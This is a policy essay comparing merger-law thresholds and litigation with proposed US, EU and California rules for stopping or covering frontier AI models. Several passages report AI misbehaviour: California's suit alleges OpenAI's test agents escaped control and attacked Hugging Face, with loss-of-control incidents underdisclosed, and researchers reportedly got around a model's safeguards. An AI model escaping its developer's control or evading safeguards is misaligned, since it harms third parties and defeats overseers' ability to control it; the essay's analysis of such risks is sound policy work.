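Those payments gave the states leverage. Suppose a merger is worth $5 billion to a company that has a 70 per cent chance of winning a trial six months away, and each month of waiting costs it $200 million. The risk of losing costs the company $1.5 billion on average and the delay costs $1.2 billion, so it should be willing to make concessions worth up to $2.7 billion to settle at once. It would concede the $1.2 billion for delay even if the merger were harmless.

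The two sides settled on 21 September, shortly before waiting became expensive. In the *Proposed Consent Decree* (2026), the companies denied breaking any law but promised to release at least 30 films a year in cinemas for two years and 32 a year for the next three, and to sell several cable channels, including Comedy Central and BET. The deal closed on 6 October. The case is good evidence that the presumption lets enforcers act quickly and bargain for changes, but it produced no finding on whether the original merger would have harmed anyone.

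Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thought the states had defined the market to get the share they needed. Ghosh (2026), in *Why a 1963 bank case should not decide the Paramount/Warner deal*, objected that they counted cinema films and cable channels but left out streaming, YouTube and live sport, which compete for the same viewers' time. He thought the merger could help two old studios compete with Netflix and Amazon, and suspected that the states relied on statistics because they could not explain convincingly how it would harm viewers.

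The choice of market could have decided the case. If the true market were twice as large, shares of 12 and 15 per cent would fall to 6 and 7.5 per cent, the merger would raise the HHI by only 90 points, and the presumption would no longer apply. The companies disputed the states' market definitions but accepted them for the sake of argument at this stage, so Martínez-Olguín did not rule on whether they were right.

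Ghosh's objection is stronger for viewers than for cinemas. A teenager can watch YouTube instead of a film, but a cinema has no such substitute when a studio demands a larger share of its ticket sales. But if higher ticket prices would lead enough people to watch television at home, studios would have less power over cinemas too. Economists could have tested this with evidence about how audiences respond to prices, but the case settled before trial.

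Ghosh also complained that a dozen state officials had reopened a deal that federal enforcers had cleared. He wanted Congress to provide a single expert review for national mergers. Congress faces a similar choice over who should be able to stop an AI model.

### Proposed powers to stop an AI model

Senate Republican leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and would override state AI laws. The senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters'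 *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Anthropic's October draft would require the Commerce Department to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, DC. According to TechSpot, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the model would have to pose the risk "imminently".

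On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a third proposal, for emergencies. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobey.

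| | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | Lieu bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government, but the company can go to federal court | A federal judge | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Who has the burden of proof | Unsettled; developers may have to show that they take reasonable steps | The Commerce Department | The department would need grounds for an emergency order; no burden in court reported |
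| What someone has to show | That the model is unsafe | An imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | An emergency, such as a loss of control |
| Standard of proof | No text published | None reported | None reported |
| What happens meanwhile | The block probably stands unless a court lifts it | The model probably stays available unless the judge stops it | The company must obey or face fines |

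Congress appears to have passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Everett and Gold reported on 29 September that the senators' negotiations had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Anthropic's draft appears to have no sponsor in Congress, and the Lieu bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The missing standards of proof could matter more than the differences in the table. The Senate draft, for example, gives a right to challenge a decision in federal court. The judge might hear all the evidence afresh and require the government to prove that the model is dangerous. Or the judge might ask only whether officials acted reasonably and explained their decision, as American courts usually do when they review an agency's decisions, in which case officials could win even if they were wrong about the model.

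The outcome also depends on exactly what the government has to prove. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model will enable an attack that kills 1,000 people. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. The government would therefore lose if it had to prove that the attack will happen, but it could win if it had to prove only that the model creates a serious risk of one, because it may be 90 per cent sure that the chance is about 5 per cent. The words "may be" in section 7 of the Clayton Act similarly let the government challenge a merger by proving a risk of harm to competition.

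Anthropic's draft refers to a risk, which favours the government, but the word "imminently" could remove much of that advantage. If a developer published a model's parameters and a group then needed two years to prepare a weapon, a judge might find the danger serious but not imminent. By the time the danger became imminent, the group would already have the model.

A judge can act quickly, as the Paramount case showed. Anthropic's draft would give an evaluator 72 hours to report a danger, so with another week in court the process might take ten days, which is enough if it begins before the release. A judge might also order a temporary halt, but not every federal court accepts the lenient "serious questions" test that the states used against Paramount. Under the Lieu bill, the government could act within hours.

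The government has already taken models off the market without any of these powers. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

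Officials can impose export controls without asking a judge first. That let them act quickly, but they also cut off far more people than the controls named. Anthropic's draft would prevent a repeat by barring other federal departments from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The company has an obvious interest in that provision, which would also make the court process the only federal way to stop a model. Any weakness in that process would therefore matter more.

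### Rules end up in court too

Companies can challenge a fixed rule in court, although supporters sometimes present such rules as a way to avoid long legal disputes. In February 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle in Texas struck down the FTC's new merger notification form after the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued.

The law lets the FTC demand whatever information is "necessary and appropriate" for spotting illegal mergers. Kernodle held that the benefits of a new form must therefore reasonably outweigh its costs. The new form took an average of 105 hours to complete, 68 more than the old one. The government itself estimated that the extra time would cost each filer $39,644, and all filers together about $139 million a year. For most filers, the expense would serve no purpose, because the agencies investigate only about 8 per cent of notified mergers.

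The FTC said the new form would help it catch harmful mergers and save its staff time. Kernodle found no evidence for either benefit. The FTC's lawyer could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The agency cited a study of hospital mergers that had raised prices, but it had already identified those mergers using the old form and sent second requests for more information. They went through for other reasons, such as weak evidence or a lack of money to fight them.

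The FTC might have made a better case with the figures in the ruling. The new form's extra cost of $139 million is about what 32 companies spend on second requests. About 105 companies receive a second request each year. If the form had spared 32 of them, it would have covered its extra cost even if it caught no additional illegal mergers. But the FTC did not estimate how many companies the form would spare.

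The FTC called the demand for a past example of a harmful merger that its rule would have prevented "insanely lofty". The demand was reasonable for mergers, because a harmful merger that gets past review leaves a record of higher prices. An AI regulator could not meet the same demand, because nobody can name a past catastrophe that a compute threshold would have prevented, and the threshold is meant to prevent the first one. A judge who insisted on an example would strike down almost any rule against an unprecedented danger.

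Legislators can avoid most of this problem by writing the threshold into the law. Kernodle found that the FTC had exceeded the power Congress gave it. That objection does not apply to California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because the legislature set it. The Lieu bill would be more exposed because it lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency define which companies, models and incidents it covers. Developers could challenge those definitions much as the business groups challenged the form.

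The dispute also shows why an estimate of what a rule costs to write should include the cost of defending it and perhaps of writing it again. The FTC proposed the form in 2023 and adopted a shorter version in 2024. An appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, *What's Old Is New Again*, 2026), so the old one returned in March 2026, after companies had used the new one for about a year. Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026) reports that the appeal is on hold until 31 December. The FTC hopes to publish any new proposal by then, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026).

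### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also wait until something goes wrong and then ask a court to judge what the company did. California did this on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on two laws that contain no threshold for AI models: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

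The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper supervision. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Even an emergency power to shut down a model would have been useless until someone detected the problem, and by its own account OpenAI had not.

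Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI says the July attack did not affect its customers' data. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

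A suit like this costs nothing for models that cause no trouble, which is an advantage when serious incidents are rare. It also lets the judge consider what OpenAI knew, how it supervised the tests and what it told people, none of which a compute threshold measures. But the judge will know that the attack happened, and people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has occurred. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but someone reviewing the same test plan in June might have approved it in good faith.

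The penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. If the judge instead counted each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement about safety, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants court orders that would make it change how it works. Those orders could matter more than the fines because they could affect future tests.

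California has to prove its case because it is seeking these orders and penalties, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Bonta began investigating in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The complaint says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the law presumed that a developer whose agents broke out had inadequate safeguards, OpenAI would have a strong reason to produce its records. Without that presumption, missing records weaken the state's case unless the judge orders OpenAI to hand them over.

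## Keeping the test current as capabilities change

The test can go out of date no matter who has the burden of proof. Antitrust officials have faced this problem since the 1960s. They can revise their merger thresholds without a new law because their guidelines only describe how they choose and argue cases.

### Merger thresholds since 1968

The Department of Justice's *1968 Merger Guidelines* used tables of market shares. Where the four largest firms held about 75 per cent or more of the market, the department would ordinarily challenge the purchase of a firm with 2 per cent by one with 10 per cent. The department switched to the HHI in its *1982 Merger Guidelines*. The last column below applies each test to the merger of E and F in the six-firm market, which raises the HHI by 200 points, to 2,050.

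| Guidelines | Main threshold in a concentrated market | Are E and F above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Four largest firms have about 75%; merging firms have at least 4% each, 10% and 2%, or 15% and 1% | Yes |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800, up by 100 or more | Yes |
| 1992 | Same figures as 1982 | Yes |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500, up by more than 200 | No |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800, or merged share above 30%; in both cases HHI up by more than 100 | Yes |

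The 1968 market-share thresholds correspond to an HHI rise of only 30 to 40 points (a firm with 10 per cent that buys one with 2 per cent adds 2 × 10 × 2 = 40). The rise that put a merger at risk of challenge therefore went from about 30 points to 100, then to 200, and back to 100. In 2010 the merger of E and F would not have triggered the presumption, but the Department of Justice wrote that mergers like theirs "often warrant scrutiny".

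E and F's market is the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the officials' views. The Department of Justice says the agencies went back to the older figures in 2023 because they thought these better reflected the law and the risk of harm. New evidence could justify such a change, but so could new political preferences. Studies of past mergers are too uncertain to settle which figures are right.

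The officials whom each president appoints are therefore best placed to weaken the test, but so far they have mostly held back. Ferguson (2025), President Trump's FTC chairman, kept the thresholds adopted under President Biden. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, he argued that guidelines which changed with every administration would become "largely worthless to businesses and the courts". The law does not require this restraint. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, so a president who wanted laxer thresholds could now press both agencies to adopt them.

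The Supreme Court's figure of 30 per cent has stood since 1963. Officials can neither weaken nor correct it, and suitable cases seldom reach the Court.

The Justice Department recognised early that its numerical thresholds would not suit every merger. In 1968 it made an exception for industries that "basic technological changes" were creating or transforming. Market shares might be a poor guide there, so it would weigh a wider range of evidence. In 1982 it warned that its HHI categories "suggest greater precision than is possible", and that mergers just above and just below a threshold raise similar concerns.

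### FTC v. Meta

Weighing a wider range of evidence takes time, and the evidence can go out of date before the case ends. In December 2020 the FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC said Meta had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market it limited to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. The FTC lost on 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial.

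The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes how much Facebook and Instagram had changed. Americans now spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. Short videos by strangers, chosen by an algorithm, had largely replaced that content. TikTok, which offers much the same thing, arrived in the United States only in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month by 2025.

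Judge James Boasberg decided that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market. Suppose people spend 100 hours on the four apps in the FTC's market, 80 of them on Meta's apps, and another 100 hours on TikTok and YouTube. Meta then has 80 per cent of the FTC's market but only 40 per cent of the wider one. The law firm Steptoe notes that Boasberg considered including TikTok alone enough to defeat the FTC's case.

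The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of its position when it bought the two apps. Boasberg's findings were therefore up to date, but if the FTC was right about 2012 and 2014, the findings came too late to help anyone. Boasberg remarked that the apps had changed each time he examined them, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*.

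The delay may not be the only reason the FTC lost. Boasberg had warned it early that its allegations would be hard to prove. A market-share presumption would not have avoided the problem, since someone would still have had to decide whether TikTok was in the market.

Developers assess AI models in weeks or months, but their conclusions can become outdated even if nobody retrains the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. Users also find new ways around its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a procedural failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Assessors therefore have to keep re-examining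 AI models, as Anthropic now does in its Risk Reports.

### How a compute threshold drifts

AI capabilities can change a lot within a year. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard test setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Although the test doesn't measure danger, a regulator who had picked 50 per cent in March as the sign of a distant model would have had at most eight months to prepare for it.

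A compute threshold becomes obsolete gradually, as it covers more models that lawmakers did not have in mind. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when President Biden's order used that figure in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number would nearly double each year. If a full set of safety tests cost a million dollars per model, as in the earlier example, the total would rise from about 30 million dollars to more than 200 million, and many of the models tested would be well behind the leading ones.

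Meanwhile, better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for language models to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data end before reasoning models arrived, so the pace may be different now.

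Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could produce the same ability with 10²⁶ operations eight months later, and the American laws would no longer cover the model. About 35 months after the first model, 10²⁵ operations would be enough, and the EU's presumption would not apply either. These periods would be 5 months and 22 months at the fast end of the range, and 14 months and about five years at the slow end.

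The two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold, so a single number cannot serve both to warn early of new dangers and to control known ones. Lawmakers have to raise the threshold to keep the list of covered models short, which makes sense for early warning because new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. They have to lower it to keep catching the same ability, in this example to an eighth of its original level after two years, which makes sense for controlling a danger that people already know about.

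It is also becoming less clear which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing that generates artificial training data, or count a stretch of training twice if the run fails and restarts. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing used to run it might count as training. Companies would prefer the answers that kept their models below the threshold, and each state might answer differently.

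*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) found a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, which applies to "models" although the danger may come from systems or agents built from them. Several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs at the time, and Caputo thought that growth in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might be ending. If Epoch AI's projection is right, the number of very large training runs will keep growing, so a compute threshold can still give early warning. But, as DeepSeek's results showed, such a threshold leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers questions.

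In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little or nothing. Regulators therefore need the power to change the metric as well as the threshold.

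### Who can move the threshold

Some thresholds in merger law change automatically. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies of deals above a certain size, originally 50 million dollars. The law firm Much Shelist explains that the FTC must adjust this figure every year in line with gross national product. It rose to 133.9 million dollars in 2026, according to Davis Polk's *2026 HSR Act jurisdictional thresholds, filing fees and interlocking director thresholds announced* (2026). Companies gain nothing by lobbying the FTC over the yearly figure, because the FTC does not choose it. A formula for AI would need an equally neutral index of training efficiency, but developers hold most of the data needed for it and could weaken the test by underreporting their progress.

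In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, a procedure that lets it amend details of a law without passing a new one. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators if the number of operations stops being a useful measure. This is the most flexible of the arrangements, so the Commission is also the body that could do most to weaken the test. Companies or national governments might persuade it that a higher threshold would help European industry. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act, but they would have to organise an objection in time.

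California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Weakening or improving the threshold therefore requires a public vote, and companies that like the current threshold only have to block a bill to keep it. If they succeed, the law will exempt more capable models each year as training methods improve.

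The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials could shorten a list of covered models that had grown too long, but they could not extend it to smaller models that had gained a dangerous ability. Officials sympathetic to the industry could also weaken the test on their own.

American rulemaking is also slow. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly five during an 18-month rulemaking. Agencies can skip some steps when they have good reason, as the Commerce Department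 did in October 2023 when it restricted sales of AI chips to China.

Courts now give agencies less room to adapt a definition. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. A court upheld the definition because the law was unclear and judges at the time deferred to reasonable agency readings. They stopped doing so after *Loper Bright*. Congress can avoid this problem by expressly telling an agency to update a definition. But if the law mentions only the number of operations, a judge might still reject a switch to another measure.

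### Comparing models with one another

Lawmakers can also define the threshold by comparison with other models, so that it moves without an official decision. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. Developers could not have avoided coverage by training more efficiently, because the level of performance was fixed. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than 100 million dollars. That requirement would have exempted more and more models above 10²⁶ operations as computing became cheaper. Under the earlier version, though, developers could have argued over which benchmarks to use.

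The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities instead refers to the most advanced current models, so the standard rises as they improve. This keeps the category small, but a model can leave it without becoming any safer. Suppose a law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest one. If the largest model used 10²⁷ operations, a model that used 2 × 10²⁶ is covered. Once someone trains a model with 3 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 3 × 10²⁶ and the older model is no longer covered, even if it can still help a novice make a weapon. Each time the leading developers trained a larger model, they would loosen the test for other developers.

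Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with the private sector. That would bring the test closer to the danger, but it would also give the companies consulted a say in which of their own models count as dangerous.

A law could also cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, and stop covering each model once they do. American chemical law works a little like this, because it treats any substance missing from an official list as new and subjects it to special controls. Such a law would automatically cover each new generation of models. But a regulator that is short of staff or under pressure from developers could declare too early that it understands a model, and a model that regulators understand can still be dangerous.

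### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer revisions, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. Legislators can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

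A covered company would report regularly on any major new capability in its models, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model counted as a new one. Its duties could extend to dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as someone stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system. Because coverage would not depend on test results, developers would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan think could arise if those abilities directly triggered coverage.

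However, a spending trigger also goes out of date. A company that spends 400 million dollars and increases its budget by half each year will pass 1 billion in the third year, even if it remains far behind the leaders. Better methods have the opposite effect. If the computing for some ability costs 1 billion dollars today and the amount needed halves every eight months, the same ability will cost 125 million in two years, even if the price of computing stays the same. A developer could then build a model with that ability and spend too little for the law to cover it.

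Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, though they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal is therefore better suited to finding new dangers at the leading companies than to controlling existing ones elsewhere.

A company could try to evade the test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts can already treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious when so few firms are involved. A company that labelled part of its AI spending as ordinary cloud computing might be harder to spot. Legislators can also raise the spending threshold, as California did with its revenue threshold.

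### From principles to rules

Regulators could also wait to write detailed tests. *From Principles to Rules* recommends that they start by requiring developers to follow broad principles of safe development and release. Regulators would closely supervise how developers did so and urgently build their own expertise. They would probably add more specific rules over time. The paper assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Under those conditions, a detailed rule can soon become outdated, and companies may comply with it without making anything safer.

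The Justice Department's 1968 exception for industries in technological upheaval rested on similar reasoning. But merger policy has not moved steadily from principles towards rules. The department's first guidelines contained its most detailed tables. By 2010 the agencies were stressing that their thresholds were not "a rigid screen", and in 2023 they moved part of the way back towards firmer thresholds. Anthropic also began with preset thresholds and then loosened them. In both fields, people wrote precise rules early and relaxed them when they fitted badly. This supports the advice to start with principles more than it supports the expectation that rules will follow. Regulators can write lasting rules only if the measurements stabilise, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that some tests may stay useful for less than a year.

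Developers would have the most power to weaken this system in its early years, when they are working out what the principles require. If most of them adopted a weak practice, regulators might later copy it into the rules. Close supervision is supposed to prevent this, but a legislature can easily pass the principles without funding the supervisors.

Lawmakers could limit the damage from regulatory delay by including a default rule that applies until the regulator replaces it. The final version of SB 1047 did this for its compute thresholds. A state agency was supposed to set new thresholds for 2027, but the original ones would have stayed in force until it acted, so developers could not have escaped the law just because the agency was late.
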